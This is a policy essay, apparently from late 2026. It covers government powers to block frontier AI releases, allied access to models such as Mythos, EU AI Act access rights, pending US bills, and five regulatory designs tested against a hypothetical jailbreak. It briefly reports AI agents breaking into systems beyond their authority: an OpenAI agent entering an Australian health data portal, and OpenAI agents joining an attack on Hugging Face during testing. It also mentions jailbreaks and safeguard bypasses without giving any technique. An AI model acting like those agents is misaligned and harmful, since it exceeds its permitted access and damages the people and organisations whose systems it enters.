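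Early testing also gives the British government time to warn British companies. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that after UK AISI tested Mythos, officials worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on precautions (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Delays to British access would also affect Australia, because UK AISI agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and would have less to share if it saw models later.

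On 23 September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files. An accident like this can harm a country even if nobody there uses the model, so allies have an interest in testing even the models they don't want to buy.

While defenders wait for access, flaws in their systems stay unfixed. Anthropic counts at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's October report. But no American partner will search the payment software that a Portuguese bank wrote for itself.

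### What the EU's powers can and cannot do

Britain could have given its institute a legal right to see models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, planned to make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory and was confident that President Trump wouldn't object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Sixteen months later, the minister in the Lords was still relying on voluntary cooperation and existing regulators.

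The EU has legislated on access, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out the two main provisions in its AI Act. Article 91 lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

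RUSI contrasts the European process with the American review, in which officials also see models early but apply a classified threshold. A developer can read the European conditions in advance. The EU's AI Office may evaluate a model to determine whether the developer has complied with the AI Act, if the documents don't settle this, or to investigate a serious risk at European level.

These powers have three limits for a government that wants a model it can't get:

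- The Act applies to models that a developer places on the European market. A developer that supplies a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, has probably not done so.
- The office gets access to check the model. It can't pass the model to a bank or a hospital that wants to look for flaws, and ENISA had to negotiate for Mythos 5 because it isn't the regulator.
- The strongest penalty is to take the model off the European market, which is no threat to a developer that is already keeping it away from Europeans.

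The AI Office may have a way around the first limit. Anthropic sells Fable in Europe, and each Fable shares its underlying model with a Mythos. The Office could argue that this puts the underlying model on the European market, and that the Office needs to test it without the classifiers. This reading seems reasonable because the Act regulates models, not product names, but no court is known to have considered it. If the US government then forbade Anthropic to hand over the version without classifiers, Anthropic would have to break US or EU rules or stop selling in Europe.

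Even where the law clearly applies, the EU's AI Office may not get all the access it needs. RUSI notes that outside evaluators are meant to get "appropriate access" under the EU's code of practice, which doesn't define the term, and that developers are reluctant to be open with the AI Office because it is a regulator. UK AISI can't fine anyone, which probably helps explain why it has usually seen new models first.

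### Announcements, money and contracts

Allied politicians have talked a lot about technological independence since June, but much of what they point to was already under way. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, argued for more control and leverage over AI on 28 April, six weeks before the order (Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026)). Latin America's Latam-GPT dates from February. The table separates promises from what has already happened.

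| Place | Announced or proposed | Done |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A package on technological sovereignty, with an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure | ENISA obtained Mythos 5 |
| UK | £1.6 billion for domestic AI: £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. An industry group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model | The government's fund has invested in firms such as Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine |
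| Japan | Requests to Washington for access | The government and several financial institutions obtained Mythos Preview |
| Singapore | None cited | The national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba |
| Latin America | Latam-GPT, linked to the region's first supercomputing centre | None cited |

The completed items suggest that governments mostly dealt with the immediate problem by asking for the American model. Singapore made the clearest turn to open weights, and RUSI expects more such moves from developing economies if American models become harder to access. The June order did not necessarily cause any of this, since free Chinese models were already attractive before Mythos was known.

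Customers could also ask American companies for guarantees. Microsoft has promised European customers that it will go to court if a government orders it to suspend its services there. Such a promise has some value, because Anthropic did not sue in June and left the challenge to one of its customers. But a lawsuit takes months, and a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey the order in the meantime. A bank can negotiate a contract that compensates it for losing a model, but the contract can't oblige the supplier to break American law.

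### Would a national model solve the problem?

The case for a national model starts from Washington's ability to cut off a foreign customer overnight, which is no longer in doubt. The harm from a cutoff is easier to dispute. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, older models kept working throughout, and the minister told the Lords that many basic precautions blunt the new models' attacks. RUSI likewise worries that attention to frontier models distracts organisations from weak passwords and phishing. A longer exclusion from a Mythos-class model would be more serious, particularly if criminals got a comparable one first.

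The argument is weakest in its next premise, that the country could build a good enough replacement. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions", using data from the BBC and the Met Office. A model at that price might serve schools or hospitals well, but it would be very unlikely to match Mythos at finding flaws, which is the ability the country had lost. Anthropic attributes that skill to general coding ability, and developers get that from expensive training that a cheap model would not receive.

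A domestic model could still be subject to American control, although its supporters assume otherwise. Critics usually point out that it would run on chips designed by American companies, often in data centres that American companies own. They are right about the cloud, because if the model runs on servers rented from Amazon or Microsoft, an American order could stop it about as quickly as one stopped Fable 5.

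Losing access to new chips would affect an ally more slowly. The United States can refuse to license them, as it does for China, but chips already installed in Manchester would keep working. A country that owns its hardware and holds a model's weights could keep an existing service running for years, though it would struggle to train the next generation. A national model on owned chips therefore protects much better against a sudden cut-off than against a long one.

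But the country could get this protection without training its own model, by running somebody else's open-weight model on the same hardware. That would cost a fraction as much and probably work better. Tarassenko rejected Chinese open models "for obvious reasons", without explaining them. The obvious worry is hidden behaviour that testers fail to find. That risk is a good reason not to let such a model administer a ministry's network, but it matters less for an emergency replacement that checks code in a closed system, where a person reviews each result. Officials would have to set up and test the replacement in advance, because they may get only hours of warning, as happened in June.

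The British government has a different aim. In the Lords debate, the minister said that sovereignty was less about controlling models than about supplying technologies that others can't do without, and she named AI hardware as one of Britain's best chances. The government's hardware plan includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. If a British company made a part that American developers needed, the American government would have more to lose by cutting off Britain's access to models. Developing such a part would take years, and the leverage it gave Britain would be limited. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, yet the Dutch government still restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

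UK AISI may already give Britain some leverage of this kind. American developers use its findings to fix their models, and the White House dropped its request 17 days after the press reported it. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought together ministers and technology executives, so it is unclear how much the institute's usefulness mattered. If its budget is eight times that of the American centre, the institute costs about $80 million a year, far less than a frontier model would. It can help only while developers are free to give it access to their models.

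## Should a government be able to block a release, and under what rules?

No US statute puts an official in charge of deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop two models. Anthropic lost the most from that order, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay two days earlier asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei had in mind a letter that lacked standards and relied on disputed facts.

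### The case for a power to block

The argument needs four premises:

1. A released model can badly harm people who had no part in the decision to release it.
2. The developer gains from the release and would pay for only part of the harm.
3. Only the state knows about some of the threats.
4. Weaker measures, such as audits and lawsuits, would sometimes come too late.

Someone can attack a hospital using a model that the hospital has never heard of. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants the government to regulate them much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The comparison is weak in one respect, because inspectors can test an aircraft's design and maintenance, but much of the harm from a model would come through a malicious user looking for a way past the tests. Opponents can add that such a user could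 often get the same help elsewhere, and that a block also hurts outsiders if it keeps the model from the people who repair the hospital's software. Both points reduce the number of releases worth blocking, but they have less force in biology, where defenders can't counter a new weapon with a software patch.

Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can easily have a financial incentive not to. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching on time is worth $200 million to a developer, and that the launch has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that costs outsiders $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, more than twice the developer's gain. If courts would make the developer pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $50 million, so it still expects to gain $150 million by launching.

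The result depends heavily on the 1% chance of harm. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is only $50 million and blocking the launch would be a mistake. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a regulator could decide badly even with better motives than the developer. A rule for every American developer would at least ease the fear of pausing alone, which led Anthropic to drop its own commitment in February.

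Intelligence agencies could brief a developer on secret threats and let it decide whether to release a model, but the briefing achieves nothing if the developer launches anyway. Secrecy also makes a bad decision to block a release easier to defend, because outsiders can't check the reason. In June the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this in the talks about the bypass. A judge can read classified evidence in private, so secret threats are a better argument for a court-supervised power to block releases than for leaving the decision to officials alone.

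Audits and lawsuits are too slow to prevent irreversible harm, such as an epidemic. Officials can often still restrict a hosted model after release, because it runs on the developer's own servers, but they cannot recall a model once its weights are public. The argument for blocking a model before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, yet the two models that the US government forced off the market were both hosted.

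### Objections to the power itself

Officials could use the power against companies they dislike. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho report concerns that the government's actions against the company could chill American innovation.

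The usual reply is that officials already have this power in practice, and that a statute could make them give reasons and face a judge. That is a good reply, but a statute would also make the power easier to use, since officials would no longer have to stretch export law. Review by a judge may not be much protection unless the law specifies who has to prove what. The two courts in the supply-chain cases put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

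Blocking releases also raises a civil-liberties objection, even if the government is impartial. Amodei warns that AI could help a state watch every citizen or entrench its own power. A government that kept the strongest models from the public while its own agencies used them would be closer to that danger. Amodei would limit the blocking power to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would add protection against favouritism, but neither measure addresses the government's own use. Congress could require agencies to report when they keep using a model they have blocked. A ban on publishing weights would also raise the prior-restraint argument that judges accepted for source code in the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion.

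Amodei himself gives two reasons not to rely on regulators' judgement: they often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, but argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. His evidence is good for hacking, where Mythos Preview found real flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons and loss of control, which he expects to become serious risks later, although the power he proposes would cover them from the start.

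The Commerce Department's testing centre could not do this work on $10 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a House draft would have given the centre $300 million over three years, ten times its current rate. Private evaluators could supply some expertise, but an evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), under the bill that grew out of the draft, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these evaluators were independent of the industry.

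A block also keeps the model from defenders. Officials can reduce this drawback by restricting a model to selected partners instead of blocking it entirely, as they did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. But then they have to choose the partners, which gives them another opportunity for favouritism.

Finally, users can move to models that the US government doesn't control. If leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind American ones at hacking, a block of a few weeks still keeps the newest abilities from most attackers, while a year-long block mainly hurts American customers. An American power to block releases can therefore give people time to repair software, but it can't stop a capability from eventually becoming available elsewhere.

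### What developers, officials and critics want

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's legislative proposal, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The government could "block or deter" a dangerous release, with fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. If the government could only fine a developer, the developer could still release the model and pay. Amodei would let either a government agency or licensed private organisations do the testing.

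Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps generic drugs off the market. The size thresholds address this objection for small companies, but not for a large developer that wants to publish its model's weights, because it could not recall them if the government later ordered it to.

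In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether a model can be deployed, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Its plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety.

By September OpenAI's position was tougher. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reports, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't propose a power to block a particular release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules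 before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's demands, but the only gate Lehane describes is OpenAI's own, which a model must pass before staff can use it more widely.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to officials approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer. He told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo that Gold cites. His objection is compatible with OpenAI's call for regulation, because a company can want one set of rules for every developer and still not want officials choosing its customers.

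Some supporters of strict safety rules also disliked how the government acted in June. Brad Carson, who heads the political group Public First, told Gold that recalling a dangerous model is appropriate but called the approach to Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

The administration has resisted general restrictions on AI while keeping the ability to stop individual models, which gives it more discretion than a statute probably would. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May President Trump pulled a draft of the review order over concerns that it could slow American companies, but the next month his officials took Fable 5 off the market.

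Advocates of open models worry about any rule that treats publishing weights as a danger in itself. OpenAI signed a public letter supporting open weights, and Lehane argues that most open models are well behind the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed. He therefore wants rules that apply only to the most capable models. This would protect today's typical open model, but it doesn't resolve what should happen when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

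### Bills in Congress

| Bill | What it would allow or ban | Condition | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | A serious incident of a kind the bill defines | In a House committee |
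| American AI Security Act | The NSA could require changes before release | A review of 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension | Introduced on 10 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development | The pause lasts until Congress creates a safety agency | Introduced in both houses in September |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to what Amodei asked for. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, six weeks after his essay. According to BillTrack50, the bill sets tiers of duties that grow with a developer's size. Large developers would publish a risk framework and undergo an annual independent audit, and licensed organisations would continually assess the very largest.

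The emergency power depends on what counts as catastrophic. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June draft behind the bill defined this as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses, caused by a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed. Courts would have to handle cases quickly, and defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. A final order renewed once could last 180 days, which is longer than the lower estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking ability. A judge reviewing a renewal should therefore ask whether attackers can already get the same ability elsewhere.

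The AI Kill Switch Act has a gap in its coverage. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

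Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing models.

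None of these bills had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan then began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but the president can still veto what they pass.

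Congress often uses the annual defence bill for proposals that might not pass alone. This year's AI proposals have mostly concerned chips. A proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, while the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted another amendment, listed in the Congressional Record as "Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and AI Security Risks". That heading suggests cooperation on threats rather than a power over releases. A separate Senate bill would create reporting duties and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

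### State laws and the federal floor

States have gone further than Congress on disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set safety rules for frontier developers, and Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. According to Anthropic, the California and New York laws require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' risks. Anthropic's proposal would add regular risk reports, regular independent evaluation and a government power to block releases, which it says goes beyond current law.

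Audits are spreading too. Lehane supported audits in a Massachusetts bill. In September he endorsed two California bills, SB 813 on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks and AB 1405 on registering AI auditors and keeping them independent. The next month, California enacted a process for validating auditors. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, though Fortune (2026) reported an expert's doubts about OpenAI's motives. Lehane's proposed addition would require a developer to promptly notify an organisation if its model broke into that organisation's protected systems during testing.

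Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a baseline that Congress later adopts. CCIA, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard and argues that different state rules raise costs. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to override state laws through that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

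The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That matches Anthropic's view that Congress should not displace state law with anything weaker than its own proposal. For blocking releases, though, one federal decision-maker makes more sense than fifty state ones, because a model served over the internet crosses state lines at once and a state agency is unlikely to see the classified evidence.

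### Five designs

After the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the United States still had no clear answer on who should stop a model, what evidence should trigger that decision, and how the public would know it was justified. The table compares five answers. The export letter and the voluntary review already exist. The other rows describe plausible designs, using terms from the pending bills where they help.

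| Design | Who decides | Evidence required | Time limits | Appeal | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-specific export letter | Commerce Department | A risk that fits export law, with no published test for models | None | A lawsuit, on narrow grounds | None required |
| Voluntary review | The developer, after the NSA decides whether the model is covered | A classified hacking test | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | None | Results and detailed rules are secret |
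| Statutory licence with appeal | A federal agency | Tests against published standards, with written reasons | A fixed deadline for each decision | An independent body or a court | Decisions, with secrets removed |
| Mandatory independent audit | The developer, with an auditor checking its work | Records, tests and staff interviews | A regular schedule, such as once a year | A complaint to the body that licenses auditors | A published summary |
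| Liability after harm | A judge or jury | Proof of harm, and that the developer is legally responsible for it | None before release; cases can take years | The ordinary courts | Mostly public hearings |

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for officials to act, so a slow or understaffed agency blocks models by accident. Under an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release the model unless officials intervene, so a slow agency lets dangerous models through. The American AI Security Act falls between the two, because it requires a review but lets the developer proceed if the government misses its deadline.

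### A narrow jailbreak on the third day

Suppose a developer releases a model to the public on Monday. On Thursday, a trusted tester reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attack code for one kind of software flaw. There is no sign that anyone has used the jailbreak in an attack. Nobody has yet checked whether other models can write the same code, or whether the jailbreak also gets the model to do anything worse.

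With an **export letter**, the Commerce Secretary could act that evening. The developer would probably have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did. Of the five designs, this one provides the fastest protection if the jailbreak is serious. But no rule sets a deadline for officials to establish that the jailbreak is minor, and in June the controls lasted 18 days.

The **voluntary review** would be over, because it takes place before release. Its testers might have found the jailbreak earlier, but finding a weakness doesn't settle whether to launch. UK AISI found a jailbreak in Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic released the model anyway. On Thursday officials could only ask the developer to withdraw the model. If it refused, they would have to give up or use another power, such as an export letter.

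Under a **statutory licence**, the result would depend on the conditions Congress or the agency had written. A licence that required a model to have no jailbreaks would be useless, because no developer can promise that. A better one would set a published severity threshold for full suspension and also let the agency order a smaller step, such as blocking requests for that kind of code while testers compare the model with others. The developer could keep selling the model for other uses. To suspend the model entirely, the agency would have to explain in writing why the jailbreak met the threshold, and the developer could appeal.

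The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably not apply to this jailbreak if the final bill keeps the draft's definition of catastrophe. One kind of attack code seldom threatens 50 lives or $1 billion in damage, though it might if the flaw is in software that most hospitals use. Officials could also argue, as they did about Fable 5, that a small bypass makes a large one more likely. A provisional order on that basis could last about 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls. The time limit alone would therefore not have prevented what happened to Anthropic, but a quick hearing might have.

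A **mandatory audit** would do little that week. The developer would investigate under its own published framework and decide whether to keep the model online. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act also required companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a jailbreak that nobody has used may not qualify. The auditor could find months later that the company had ignored its own rules. Relying on an audit is sensible for a minor jailbreak, but risky if the first report understates the danger. Axios cites a proposal to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, so examiners would at least know something about the model before the report arrived.

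**Liability** would also leave the decision with the developer. If a criminal later used the jailbreak against a bank, the bank's lawyers could use Thursday's report to show that the developer had known about the weakness and kept selling the model. That gives the developer a good reason to repair the safeguards quickly. The lawsuit would be harder to win if free models could write the same code, because the developer could argue that its model made no difference. Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

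If a jailbreak really is narrow, a licence with graded steps works best, though audits or liability would also avoid a needless shutdown. But on Thursday nobody knows how narrow it is. Officials can reasonably ask for power to act before they are sure, as long as that power expires quickly unless they produce evidence. A first order might last seven days. Testers in June could probably have compared Fable 5 with weaker models in that time. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge the results to keep Fable 5 offline any longer.
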